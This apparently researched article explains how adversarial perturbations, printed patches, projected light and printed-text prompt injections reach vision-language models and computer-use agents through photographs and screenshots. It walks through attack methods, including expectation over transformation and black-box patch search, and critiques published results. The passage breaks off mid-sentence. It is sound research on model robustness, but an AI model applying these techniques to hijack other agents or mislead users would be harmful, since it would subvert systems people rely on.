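# Attacks on vision-language models through phone photographs and screenshots

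## How photographs and screenshots change an attack before the model sees it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read scanned documents, to ask about what a phone camera sees and, more recently, to operate computers. A computer-use agent is a VLM that reads screenshots and issues clicks, keystrokes or commands. An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer, or the answer the attacker wants. Researchers have known since 2013 that such images exist for neural networks. The early work used image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, and much of the theory still comes from work on classifiers.

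Most published attacks on VLMs use direct upload, where the model receives the attacker's exact file. Outside the laboratory, the model often receives a photograph or screenshot of the attack image instead, as when a person photographs a poster or an agent takes a screenshot of a webpage that contains the image. This step, called recapture, can change every pixel value in the image, which matters because many attacks consist only of small changes to pixel values.

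### How a VLM takes in an image

Software first resizes the picture to dimensions the model can handle and cuts it into small squares called patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), then adjusts each vector based on the others so that together they capture both local detail and overall structure (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). A small network called the projector converts these vectors into the language model's format. The language model then processes them as "visual tokens" in the same sequence as the words of the user's question.

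Models resize pictures in quite different ways. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, pads every picture to a square and shrinks it to 336×336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Other models keep more detail by cutting a large picture into tiles, for example of 448×448 pixels. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) explains that the encoder processes each tile separately, so patches in different tiles don't influence each other until the language model combines them. Alibaba's Qwen models use more tokens for larger pictures. An 896×896 image becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, by the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025).

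Anthropic's *Vision* guide and OpenAI's *Images and vision* guide give the image-processing rules for the companies' commercial models. Claude works with 28-pixel patches, recent OpenAI models with 32-pixel patches, and GPT-4o with 512-pixel tiles. The table below shows how the rules change an ordinary 1920×1080 screenshot. The LLaVA and OpenAI rows are calculated from the published rules.

| Model | Screenshot after resizing | Pieces |
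|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336×189, plus padding | 576 patches |
| GPT-4o, high detail | about 1365×768 | 6 tiles |
| Claude, standard tier | 1456×819 | 1,560 patches |
| Claude 4.7 and later | unchanged | 2,691 patches |
| GPT-5.5, default setting | unchanged | 2,040 patches |

The newer models leave the screenshot at full size, which removes one of the steps that could damage a fine perturbation.

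An attacker who knows which model is running may still not know which pixels reach it, because resizing also depends on the API settings and the developer's application. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000×6000 image sent to GPT-5.6. At "original" detail, the image comes to 35,344 patches, over OpenAI's limit of 30,000, and the API rejects it. At "high" detail, the API shrinks the same image to 2,500 patches and accepts it. For computer-use agents, Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide says that the API rejects oversized screenshots, so the developer's application has to shrink them first, using whatever method the developer chose.

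### Perturbations, patches and readable text

A bounded perturbation makes small changes across the picture. Write $x$ for the original image and $\delta$ for the change:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest single change in $\delta$, so limiting it to the budget $\varepsilon$ means that no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of $\varepsilon = 8$, often written 8/255, lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept to $\varepsilon \le 16$ in the camera experiments in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

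An adversarial patch occupies one region of the image, such as a sticker on an object or part of a wallpaper. Designers of patches often drop the limit on how much each pixel may change, so the patch is visible and has to look like decoration. Some patches keep the limit, however. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attack computer-use agents with image regions that cover only part of the screen and change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$.

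Readable text works quite differently. In a visual prompt injection, the image or screen contains words that the model follows as if its user had written them. The attacker needs no access to the model and no computation, only a model that can read. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, a survey of attacks on VLMs, put text in images in a category of its own and note that it has no counterpart in models that handle images alone. Text tolerates roughly what human readers tolerate: a slightly blurred photo of a sign is still a photo of a legible sign. Its weak point is size. Anthropic warns developers that downsizing can make text less legible and that heavy JPEG compression can make it difficult to read. (Some attacks exploit the resizing step itself, with instructions that appear only in the shrunken image.)

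### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the benchmark attack. Suppose the attacker wants the output $y$. The loss $L$ is a number that measures how far the model $f$ is from producing $y$. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would reduce that number. The attacker nudges every pixel one small step $\alpha$ in its direction, puts any pixel that has left the permitted range back at the edge of it (the "projection", written $\Pi$), and repeats:

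$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

Kurakin and colleagues used an early version of the search, with steps of 1 and 20 rounds at $\varepsilon = 16$. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the starting point by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, but the models tested were small classifiers of handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs.

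An attack like this, aimed at one chosen output, is called targeted. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer and raises the loss on the correct answer instead. The two differ more for VLMs than for classifiers, because the chosen output can be a long string. In the attack of Aichberger and colleagues, the agent has to write several lines in the exact format that its software converts into mouse clicks and keystrokes. Causing any wrong answer about a photograph is much easier, so targeted attacks can be expected to tolerate less damage to the image before it reaches the model.

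Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can inspect the model's weights. In the black-box case, the attacker sees only outputs. Dai and colleagues describe two ways around this. The attacker can query the target model many times and adjust the image based on its outputs, or compute the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. They also describe a gray-box case, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, and observe that most attacks on large VLMs target the encoder or projector rather than the language model. This is practical because developers reuse encoders, so an attacker who has a reused encoder has part of several models, or a close relative of that part. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 and T5Gemma 2 share one SigLIP encoder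 of about 417 million parameters, and *VTCBench* reports that Moonshot AI started the encoder of its Kimi-VL from SigLIP weights.

A universal attack is a single perturbation that works across many different pictures or, against an agent, many different user requests. Universality is separate from robustness to transformations such as rotation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) reports preliminary experiments in which perturbations universal over images were no more inherently robust to such transformations than ordinary ones.

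### Three routes to the model

Take one product photo carrying a perturbation at $\varepsilon = 8$.

A directly uploaded image arrives as the attacker made it, unless an application re-saves it on the way. PNG is lossless, so a PNG's pixel values stay intact until the model's resizing step. If an application re-saves the file as a JPEG, compression removes some of the fine detail. In either case, the attacker can reproduce most of these steps in advance to test the attack.

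A screenshot captures the photo as part of a larger image. The browser scales the photo to fit the page layout, may scale it again for a high-density display, and surrounds it with text, buttons and other pictures. The result is still clean because no lens or sensor is involved, but the photo's position varies. If the user scrolls by ten pixels, each 28-pixel patch contains a different slice of the photo. Agent software can alter the screenshot further. In the agents that Aichberger and colleagues studied, a screen parser draws numbered boxes around clickable elements and writes a text description of them, and the software then shrinks the screenshot for the VLM. The attackers had to find a region that no box crossed, keep their changes from altering the parser's output, round every change to a whole number, and replace the resizing function with an approximation that let them compute gradients.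 The text in the VLM's input also varies, since it includes the user's request, the system prompt and the record of earlier steps.

Before a phone can photograph a picture, a printer or display has to reproduce it, which introduces colour errors. Athalye and colleagues found that these errors were significant even in the best commercially available colour 3D printing. The camera's distance then determines how many pixels the picture fills in the photo. If a pattern 1,000 pixels wide fills only 300 pixels of the photo's width, each camera pixel covers about eleven of the original ones. An oblique angle turns the rectangle into a trapezoid, lighting shifts its brightness and tint, and poor focus or an unsteady hand blurs it. The sensor adds random noise. The phone's software then removes noise, sharpens edges, adjusts contrast and compresses the file, and the VLM resizes the result.

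These steps weaken attacks to very different degrees. Kurakin and colleagues applied several of them in software, one at a time, to 1,000 adversarial images at $\varepsilon = 16$ and counted how many of the successful attacks then failed against the Inception v3 classifier. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks made with the two simpler methods, and fewer than 20% of those that steered the classifier toward its least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the attacks built up through repeated small changes. These percentages are a decade old and are weak evidence about current VLMs, but a few lines of arithmetic explain the ordering.

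### Why fine patterns vanish

Suppose the perturbation is a checkerboard of +8 and −8, one pixel per square, and that some step on the route merges each 2×2 block of pixels into one by averaging. Every block contains two of each sign:

$$\frac{(+8) + (-8) + (-8) + (+8)}{4} = 0$$

The perturbation is gone and the model receives the original picture, slightly smaller. Now let the perturbation raise all four pixels in the block by 8:

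$$\frac{8 + 8 + 8 + 8}{4} = 8$$

Both attack patterns have the same budget, $\varepsilon = 8$, and both reach the encoder unchanged when the image is uploaded directly without resizing. A brightness change would also preserve both, because it shifts neighbouring pixels together and leaves the differences between them alone. Blurring or shrinking the image changes those differences.

A reduction smaller than two to one can also remove most of the checkerboard. Standard-tier Claude models shrink a 1920×1080 image to 1456×819, so each new pixel covers about 1.3 old ones in each direction. With plain area averaging, the checkerboard keeps at most about 2 of its 8 units.

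Whether a pattern survives merging also depends on its alignment. A coarser checkerboard, with squares of 2×2 pixels, is fully preserved if the squares line up with the blocks being merged. If the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, every block contains half +8 pixels and half −8 pixels, so the result is zero again. With squares of 8×8 pixels, the same shift wipes out only a quarter of the merged pixels. People don't line up phone photos to the pixel, so an attack meant for cameras needs features many pixels wide.

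Coarse patterns have two disadvantages for the attacker. They are more visible, because from a normal viewing distance the eye also averages a one-pixel checkerboard into flat colour, whereas broad blocks show up as blotches. A pattern of uniform 2×2 blocks also has only a quarter as many values to choose, so the attacker may need a larger $\varepsilon$ to compensate. The averaging arithmetic applies only to pixels. Gemma 3 averages its 4,096 patch vectors down to 256 tokens after the encoder has processed the full-size patches, so a checkerboard may already have affected the encoder's output.

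In a related result, Kurakin and colleagues found that their one-step attack survived transformations better than their more refined iterative attacks. They suspect that refinement produces combinations of exact pixel values that any disturbance breaks up. The perturbation that works best when the model reads the file directly can therefore be a poor choice for an attack through a camera.

### Optimising for the whole route

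Athalye and colleagues turned that advice into a method, expectation over transformation. The attacker no longer looks for the $\delta$ that works on the file itself. The search goes to the $\delta$ that works on average over random transformations $T$ of the file:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(f(T(x+\delta)), y)\big]$$

Here $T$ might rotate the image by a random angle, rescale it, darken it and add noise. At each step of the search, the attacker draws a fresh batch of transformations, applies them to the current image, averages the resulting gradients and moves the pixels accordingly. (The original version replaces the fixed budget $\varepsilon$ with a penalty on the colour difference that remains after the transformation.)

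In the 2×2 example, if $T$ includes the merging step, each of the four pixels contributes a quarter of the merged one, so all four have the same gradient and change by the same amount. The search therefore produces uniform blocks without the attacker having to know that they help.

The simulated test of the method against Inception v3 used 1,000 images, with scale varying from 0.9 to 1.4, rotation up to 22.5 degrees either way, and random shifts, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of the transformed copies. The physical test used 100 photos of each of two 3D-printed objects. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photos and a baseball "espresso" in 59. Athalye and colleagues call their model of printing and photography a crude approximation. To make it work, they sampled from wide ranges, varying the light from half to double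 strength and each colour channel by up to 30% to cover printer errors.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" notes that expectation over transformation offers no guarantee outside the transformations the attacker sampled. If $T$ covers rotation and brightness but the phone adds blur, then the average included no blurred copies, and nothing in the search favored the solid block over the checkerboard. Covering a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and no $\delta$ survives a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. The gradient also has to pass through $T$, so the attacker needs a workable differentiable approximation of every step, including the phone's internal processing, which the manufacturer may never have described.

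### Questions to ask of every test

An attack success rate is the share of trials that met a study's own definition of success. Its meaning can vary widely with the answers to four questions.

- What did the attacker know? The weights are the obvious item, but the user's request, the screen layout, the resizing method and the model of phone can matter as much.
- What did the attacker control? It might be the whole image, a corner of a screen or a sticker on an object. Test conditions count here too. Kurakin and colleagues printed QR codes at the corners of each page so that software could straighten every photo and crop it back to the original square, a service that ordinary phone users do not perform for an attacker.
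- Was the recapture real or simulated? Simulated blur comes from a formula that the experimenters chose. If they also optimised the attack over that formula, the test shows that the search worked and leaves open whether a camera would have spoiled the result.
- What counted as success? With their strongest one-step attack, Kurakin and colleagues could report that about two thirds of the photographed images fooled the classifier if its first guess had to be right, or about one third if any of its first five guesses would do. For an agent, success can mean that the VLM wrote a harmful command or that the command ran. It also matters whether the experimenters drew their pictures at random or kept those on which the attack already worked, and how often the model misread photographs that nobody had altered.

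## Printed patterns and projected light seen through a camera

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed perturbed images on paper, photographed them with a phone and gave the photos to the Inception v3 classifier. The model is long out of date, but the experiment tested the same images as files and as photographs, alongside clean copies. It also introduced a measure of how often photographing an image stops the attack from working, which helps interpret newer tests on VLMs.

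### What a phone photograph undid in 2016

Kurakin and colleagues printed the images on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed them with a Nexus 5x phone. They used normal indoor lighting and pointed the camera roughly straight at the page, but did not carefully control angle, distance or light. The cropping software discarded any photo in which it could not find all four corner codes, usually 3–6% of the images. The researchers did not design the attacks to account for the camera, so they treat the success rates as a lower bound on what a camera-aware attack could achieve.

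The destruction rate is the share of successful attacks that the photograph undoes. Let $N$ be the number of images that the classifier labels correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed. Let $R$ be the number of those images that it labels correctly again when it sees a photo of the perturbed printout. Then

$$d = \frac{R}{N}$$

Suppose the classifier recognises 80 clean images and a perturbation fools it on 60 of them. If photographing the 60 perturbed images restores the correct label for 15, the destruction rate is 15/60, or 25%.

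Kurakin and colleagues compared three attacks. The one-step attack moves each pixel once, by the full ε, in the direction that makes the correct label less likely. The basic iterative attack repeats this in small steps. The least-likely-label attack also takes small steps, but toward the least plausible label, so a dog might be classified as an airplane. The table gives the destruction rate for the classifier's first guess on randomly chosen images. The figure in brackets is the remaining accuracy gap between clean and perturbed photos, in percentage points.

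| ε | One-step | Basic iterative | Least-likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% (43.4) | 40.4% (23.9) | 72.2% (11.1) |
| 8 | 33.3% (21.6) | 52.1% (21.5) | 86.3% (6.9) |
| 4 | 46.7% (19.6) | 52.4% (15.7) | 90.3% (1.0) |
| 2 | 61.1% (11.2) | 71.7% (8.1) | 82.1% (3.0) |

As in the software tests, the one-step attack survived best at every ε, and a larger ε nearly always helped. The least-likely-label attack was by far the strongest on image files. At ε = 16, it left the classifier correct on 1% of the files but 60% of the photos of the same images. At ε = 4, the classifier's accuracy on clean and perturbed photos differed by one percentage point, so the attack had almost no effect.

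The gap in brackets matters because the camera itself causes errors. The classifier misclassified between 20% and 36% of the photographed clean images, depending on the batch. With the one-step attack at ε = 16, its accuracy was 36.3% on the perturbed files and 36.4% on the photos. Photographing the images undid one successful attack in eight, but it also caused errors on a similar number of images that the classifier had classified correctly as files.

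The samples are small. Each cell started from its own random draw of 102 images, and the 12.5% figure is based on about 50 images on which the attack had initially worked, so it represents roughly six recoveries. The rate also favors the least-likely-label attack because it counts any wrong label as survival, even if the attacker needed "airplane" and got "cat".

In a second set of trials, Kurakin and colleagues simulated an attacker who can choose among images. They kept only pictures on which the attack had already worked as a file, with the classifier at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. For the one-step attack at ε = 16, the destruction rate fell to 5.1%, as one might expect. But it rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative attack, and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-label attack. They suspect that high confidence often depends on the same delicate combinations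 of pixel values. An attacker who tests on files and keeps the highest-confidence results may therefore be choosing the images least likely to work once photographed.

The printouts also fooled a phone app running a different classifier from the one used to compute the perturbations. The demonstration covered several images and did not include a success rate.

### A printable patch found by queries alone

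*Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Chen and Hu, AAAI 2026) moves from classifiers to VLMs and from whole images to printed patches. In this targeted attack, the attacker sees only the text the model returns and tries to make the model answer an ordinary question about the scene with a sentence the attacker has chosen.

The attacker first pastes an everyday picture, such as one of a dog, over part of a digital image of the scene, usually at 128×128 pixels. The search may then change each pixel of the pasted picture by at most 16/255. This limit is measured from the original picture rather than the scene, so a person would presumably still see a sticker, although Liu and colleagues call their printed patches imperceptible against the background.

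Without gradients, the search has to guess a direction and check it. At each step it makes $K$ copies of the current patch, adds a different slight random noise $\delta_k$ to each, and sends them all to the VLM. A small text encoder scores how similar each reply is to the target sentence. A copy gets the vote $\varphi_k = +1$ if the similarity exceeds 0.55 and $-1$ if it does not. The search then adds up the noise patterns, weighted by their votes, and moves the perturbation $\Delta$ one unit in the resulting direction:

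$$\Delta' = \Delta + \frac{\sum_k \varphi_k\,\delta_k}{\big\|\sum_k \varphi_k\,\delta_k\big\|}$$

The search moves the patch toward noise that brought the reply close to the target and away from noise that did not. It can use up to 10,000 queries in total to set the 49,152 colour values of a 128×128 patch.

At the start of the search, when every reply is far from the target, every vote is −1 and the formula's sum is just random noise with its sign reversed. A caption of a desk has almost nothing in common with a threatening sentence, so the search would wander until some copy happened to cross the threshold, and the paper does not explain how it gets that far. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a search that keeps a noise pattern whenever it brings the reply closer to the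 target than the current patch does, even if both replies are still far away. The search places its patches by blacking out one square of the image at a time and measuring how much the model's reply changes.

Liu and colleagues add two constraints meant to make the patch blend in:

- The spatial constraint rewards mutual information between the patch and the regions around it, up to eight windows of the same size. Mutual information measures how well the pixel values in one region predict those in another, so a patch that continues the surrounding tones scores higher than one with an abrupt edge.
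- The spectral constraint works on the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine waves. One part keeps the patch's mixture close to that of the region it covers. Another part compresses both the patch and the whole image and penalises differences between the results, so that the patch should lose the same kind of detail as everything around it.

Both constraints might also help a patch still work when photographed, because they discourage the isolated fine detail that blurring and shrinking remove. However, Liu and colleagues photographed only patches made with the complete method, so their results don't show how much either constraint contributed.

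To account for the camera, the search uses a form of expectation over transformation. It varies brightness and saturation slightly, rotates the patch by up to 30 degrees either way, rescales it by up to 15% and bends it as if it were printed on cloth. The listed transformations don't include blur or sensor noise, two of the steps that did the most damage in the 2016 simulations. The range of scales is also narrow, since photographing the patch from twice the expected distance halves its size in the picture.

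The four target models were LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2, open models from 2022 and 2023 that are far behind current systems. The digital tests used pictures from two standard collections, MS-COCO and VQAv2, and pictures that the image generator DALL-E 3 made from captions. For the physical test, Liu and colleagues printed patches, stuck them up in real scenes and took 100 photographs. The table gives the share of replies that exactly matched the target text, averaged over classification, captioning and question answering. The digital figures are for MS-COCO.

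| Model | "I don't know", file | "I don't know", photo | Threatening sentence, file | Threatening sentence, photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.5% | 75.7% | 82.9% | 71.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 82.9% | 69.9% |
| Flamingo | 84.7% | 71.5% | 78.0% | 71.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 86.6% | 73.1% | 82.3% | 70.7% |

The camera seems to have weakened the attack by only 7 to 14 points, while random transformations applied in software weakened it by 5 points on LLaVA-1.5. The drop is not a destruction rate, because the files and the photographs show different scenes. The paper also leaves out the camera, the lighting, the distances and angles, and the printed size of the patch. It doesn't report the number of objects or scenes either, which matters because a hundred photos of a few scenes would be much weaker evidence than a hundred photos of different scenes.

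There is also no result for photographs without a patch. This matters for "I don't know", which a model might output for a poor photo anyway. It matters much less for the threatening sentence about wanting to destroy the world, since no VLM would caption a desk that way by accident. The attack produced an exact sentence around 70% of the time, through a camera and using only the model's text replies. This is a far stronger result than the 2016 photographs would suggest for a targeted attack. It needs independent replication, with the conditions recorded, before anyone relies on the number.

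### Coloured light in place of ink

In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) shine a coloured triangle onto the object instead of sticking a printed patch on a surface. Nine numbers describe the triangle: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for the angles at which its corners sit on a circle. An evenly coloured triangle has no fine detail for a camera to lose, so by the averaging argument it should survive blur, shrinking and compression almost intact. However, the attacker has a very small range of patterns to choose from, and the triangle is plainly visible.

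A genetic algorithm searches for the triangle. It keeps a population of 50 triangles, combines the parameters of the more successful ones, alters some at random and repeats for up to 200 generations. A triangle is successful if it makes the model give less probability to the correct label and spread the rest over many wrong ones. The attacker therefore needs the model's label probabilities, which a chat service does not normally show, but does not need its weights. The circle's radius is at most a fifth of the image's shorter side, so the triangle covers no more than about 5% of a square image.

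The attack directly targeted four versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and whose vision encoder many VLMs reuse. Each version had to label 300 pictures by choosing from 80 object names. With the triangle added in software at 50% opacity, accuracy fell from 97% to 29% for OpenCLIP, from 98% to 23% for Meta-CLIP, from 98% to 36% for EVA-CLIP and from 93% to 11% for OpenAI's CLIP. Zhao and colleagues then gave the altered pictures to six VLMs with CLIP-type encoders: two LLaVA models, two versions of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and OpenFlamingo. All six are old open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged their answers to questions about the pictures. The share of correct answers fell from 68% to 24% for LLaVA-1.5, from 64% to 26% for LLaVA-1.6, and from 63% to 6% and from 54% to 10% for the two BLIP-2 versions. Consistency scores for captions fell less, by 16 to 28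 points.

Some of this damage may occur because a half-opaque triangle can hide the part of an object that identifies it. Zhao and colleagues' attack beat earlier lighting attacks by a wide margin, but they did not report how the models performed with triangles of random shape, colour and position. It is therefore unclear how much of the damage came from the search and how much any bright triangle would cause.

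The physical version needs a flashlight, a sheet of coloured transparent plastic and a paper template with a triangular hole. The experimenters first filmed the unlit object for a few seconds with a phone on a tripod and ran the search on frames from that video. They measured the plastic's colour through the same camera, because real sheets don't come in every colour the software can produce. They then cut the template with a protractor, projected the triangle onto the chosen spot and filmed again. The attacker therefore knew the object, the viewpoint and the camera, and the phone stayed in the same position throughout.

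The CLIP tests measured the attack's success as the share of video frames that the model misclassified. The models ranked differently under real light than in the digital test. OpenAI's CLIP lost the most accuracy in the digital test, but on video it was among the models with lower attack success rates, and its attention maps barely changed. EVA-CLIP was the most resistant in the digital test but among the models with higher rates on video. The frames in a 5 to 7 second clip from a fixed camera are nearly identical, so a high rate is evidence that the attack was stable in one set-up, but little evidence of how many set-ups would work.

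The physical evidence for LLaVA, BLIP and OpenFlamingo consists of selected examples, with no success rate. Under the projected light, one model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. Small VLMs also make mistakes like these on awkward photographs that nobody has tampered with.

### Errors from unusual viewpoints alone

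An experiment without patterns, stickers or projected light can help estimate how often VLMs make such mistakes. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed only the object's pose and size. Their software cuts the object out of a photograph, builds a 3D model from that single view, adjusts it, and uses an image generator to put it back into the scene with plausible shadows. It searches over three rotations, two shifts and a scale to find the poses that confuse a VLM most.

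The useful control is a set of ten random poses for each picture. The table compares accuracy on these poses with accuracy on the original picture and on the pose at the centre of the region that the search found.

| Model and task | Original | Random poses | Searched pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, naming objects | 98.0% | 62.6% | 18.0% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L/14, naming objects | 84.0% | 57.0% | 18.7% |
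| LLaVA-1.5 7B, answering questions | 68.6% | 56.3% | 53.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B, answering questions | 71.2% | 54.3% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o, answering questions | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.3% |

Random poses account for 19 of the 25 points lost by GPT-4o and 12 of the 15 lost by LLaVA-1.5. The search made a large difference for the models that name objects but a small one for the VLMs that answer questions. When an attack makes one of these VLMs misread an object from an odd angle, the angle itself may therefore explain most of the attack's success.

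The pictures in that table are generated, so flaws in the generation may cause some of the errors. Ruan and colleagues trained a separate model to steer the search away from unnatural results. This raised GPT-4o's average rating of the pictures' realism from 1.6 to 2.5, which is still modest if the scale ran to 5, as it did for the training data.

They therefore filmed 12 real traffic and household objects in the same poses, which gave 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP named all 12 objects correctly in their natural positions and none in the generated pictures. It was right on 51.3% of the real frames. By a measure analogous to the destruction rate, filming the real objects undid about half of the attack, even though the attack contained no fine pattern for the camera to damage. Ruan and colleagues attributed this to differences between generated and real images and to variation in camera settings.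 LLaVA-1.5 chose the right name from a list for 83.3% of the natural photos, 25.0% of the generated pictures and 33.6% of the real frames. No real frames were filmed with random poses, so the physical test cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy the search caused.

Ruan and colleagues also collected 215 of the hardest generated and real pictures into a benchmark. Most of the 13 VLMs tested on it scored below 50%, and Claude 3 scored 30.0%. These models are again old, so none of the figures carries over to the systems of 2026. However, *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) reports that changes of shape, in the form of simulated wrinkles, still mislead VLMs.

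### Phone photographs and current commercial models

No published test appears to have printed or displayed a low-ε perturbation, photographed it with a phone and given the photo to a commercial VLM from 2025 or 2026. In related work, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) includes screenshots of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet misdescribing perturbed images, but these record the conversations and were not fed back to the models as attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that perturbations computed on public CLIP models transfer to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker who can put readable words on a physical object, as in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026), needs no perturbation.

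The nearest match is *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which designs printable patches meant to make VLMs misdescribe road scenes, for example by reporting a stop sign that is not there. GPT-4o helps choose a surface in the scene where someone could plausibly attach a patch. A search then optimizes the patch's shape and content together, using open image encoders as stand-ins for the target model. The main tests added the patch digitally to 992 frames from nuScenes, a collection of driving images, without printing or photographing it. An attack counted as successful if the model's description was close enough to the one the attacker wanted. The reported success rate was 40.3% for GPT-4o and lower for the two newer models, at 26.1% for GPT-4.1 and 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Without a patch, the rate was zero, and two earlier patch methods stayed below 2% on all three models.

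It is hard to predict from these results how a phone camera would affect a low-ε attack on such a model. Attacks that steer a commercial VLM toward a chosen description are usually iterative and targeted, and in 2016 photographs undid attacks of that kind 72–90% of the time. But the 2016 attacks were not designed to survive resizing. Guo and colleagues optimise their patch over random crops and rescaled versions of the scene, which should favour coarser features, and they add expectation over transformation at the end. Current models also keep more of a photo's detail than Inception v3 did, which could preserve a perturbation or help the model recognise what is really there.

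The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. It would need clean and perturbed printouts of the same images, plus printouts with random noise at the same ε, all photographed with several phones from several distances. The original files would also be uploaded directly for comparison. The noisy printouts would show how many errors come from poor image quality alone. None of the physical tests on VLMs described here reported this control.

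## Printed signs that models follow as instructions

Printed words survive being photographed far better than perturbations do, because developers train VLMs to read. The training pictures include street signs, packaging, menus and scanned pages, shown at many sizes and angles and often in poor light. This training makes models recognize common words under varied conditions, in roughly the way that expectation over transformation makes a single pattern work under them, so the attacker doesn't need to do that optimization.

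Printed text also changes pixel values much more than the perturbations described earlier. Black ink on white paper can change a value by more than 200 units out of 255, compared with 8 or 16 for those perturbations. When the sign is close to the camera, the strokes of each letter are several pixels wide, so blurring softens their edges but leaves the middle dark. If one letter is unreadable in the photo, the model can often infer it from the rest of the word.

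### How large the letters have to be

A letter of height $s$ at distance $d$ spans an angle of $\arctan(s/d)$. For a 10 cm letter at 10 m, that is about 0.57 degrees. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide that covers 70 degrees has about 57 pixels per degree, so the letter is

$$0.57 \times \frac{4000}{70} \approx 33 \text{ pixels}$$

high. If software then shrinks the photograph to 1,000 pixels wide, about 8 pixels remain. (An ordinary lens spreads the pixels slightly unevenly, so a letter in the centre of the picture would get nearer 29, or 7 after shrinking.) LLaVA-1.5, which works at 336 pixels, would receive a letter less than 3 pixels high.

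An informal test in 2025 found that chatbots could reliably read text down to about 11 pixels. That figure appears to be a font size, and a capital letter in 11-pixel Arial is only about 8 pixels high. By that measure, the letter is easy to read in the full photograph and right at the limit in the reduced one. If the figure is instead the height of the letters, the reduced letter is too small. The tester used crisp black text on white screenshots, tried most variations only five to ten times and did not keep the results. Letters in a photograph would probably have to be larger, while newer models may be able to read smaller ones.

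The required letter height grows in proportion to the distance. Letters have to be half a metre high to fill the same 8 pixels from 50 m away. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 m in about 0.7 seconds, so a sign needs large letters to influence a moving car in time.

### Words chosen to fit the scene

A model that can read a sign may still ignore it. Early attacks pasted a wrong answer across the middle or margin of a picture and had mixed success. Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *SceneTAP*, fitted the words to the scene. They compared four kinds of text on 100 pairs of pictures and questions, using LLaVA-1.5. Words worked best when they were plausible answers to the question and also suited the picture, and worst when they met neither condition. They also moved a single word across each of two pictures in steps of 10 pixels. The word had the strongest effect near the object the question was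 about, such as beside a towel when the question was about its colour.

In the full attack, GPT-4o receives the picture, the question and the correct answer. It picks a wrong answer of one to three words and a surface where the words could plausibly appear, and an image generator paints them there. With the added text, the average success rate rose from 15.8% to 33.8% against GPT-4o and from 26.0% to 56.6% against three open models. The rates without added text reflect ordinary mistakes, which were very common on open-ended questions.

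The averages hide large differences between tasks. When GPT-4o had to choose between two names for an object, the added word raised its error rate from 0.2% to 7.8%. On two-choice commonsense questions, it raised the rate from 6.6% to 39.0%. This suggests that a misleading word has the most effect when the picture leaves some doubt about the answer.

Cao and colleagues also printed the words for four scenes, stuck them up and took new photographs. The printed words still misled models, including GPT-4o, but four chosen cases aren't enough to estimate a success rate. The attacker must know the question in advance and plan new text for each picture, which is unrealistic against a moving robot.

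### One sign for many views

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on machines that act on a VLM's answer. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", and embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine. The attacker cannot touch the machine or its software and can only show its camera a sign, but knows the system prompt and can query the same VLM offline.

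The machine's exact view is unknown, so the search looks for one sign design $\pi$ that works across $n$ pictures of the scene:

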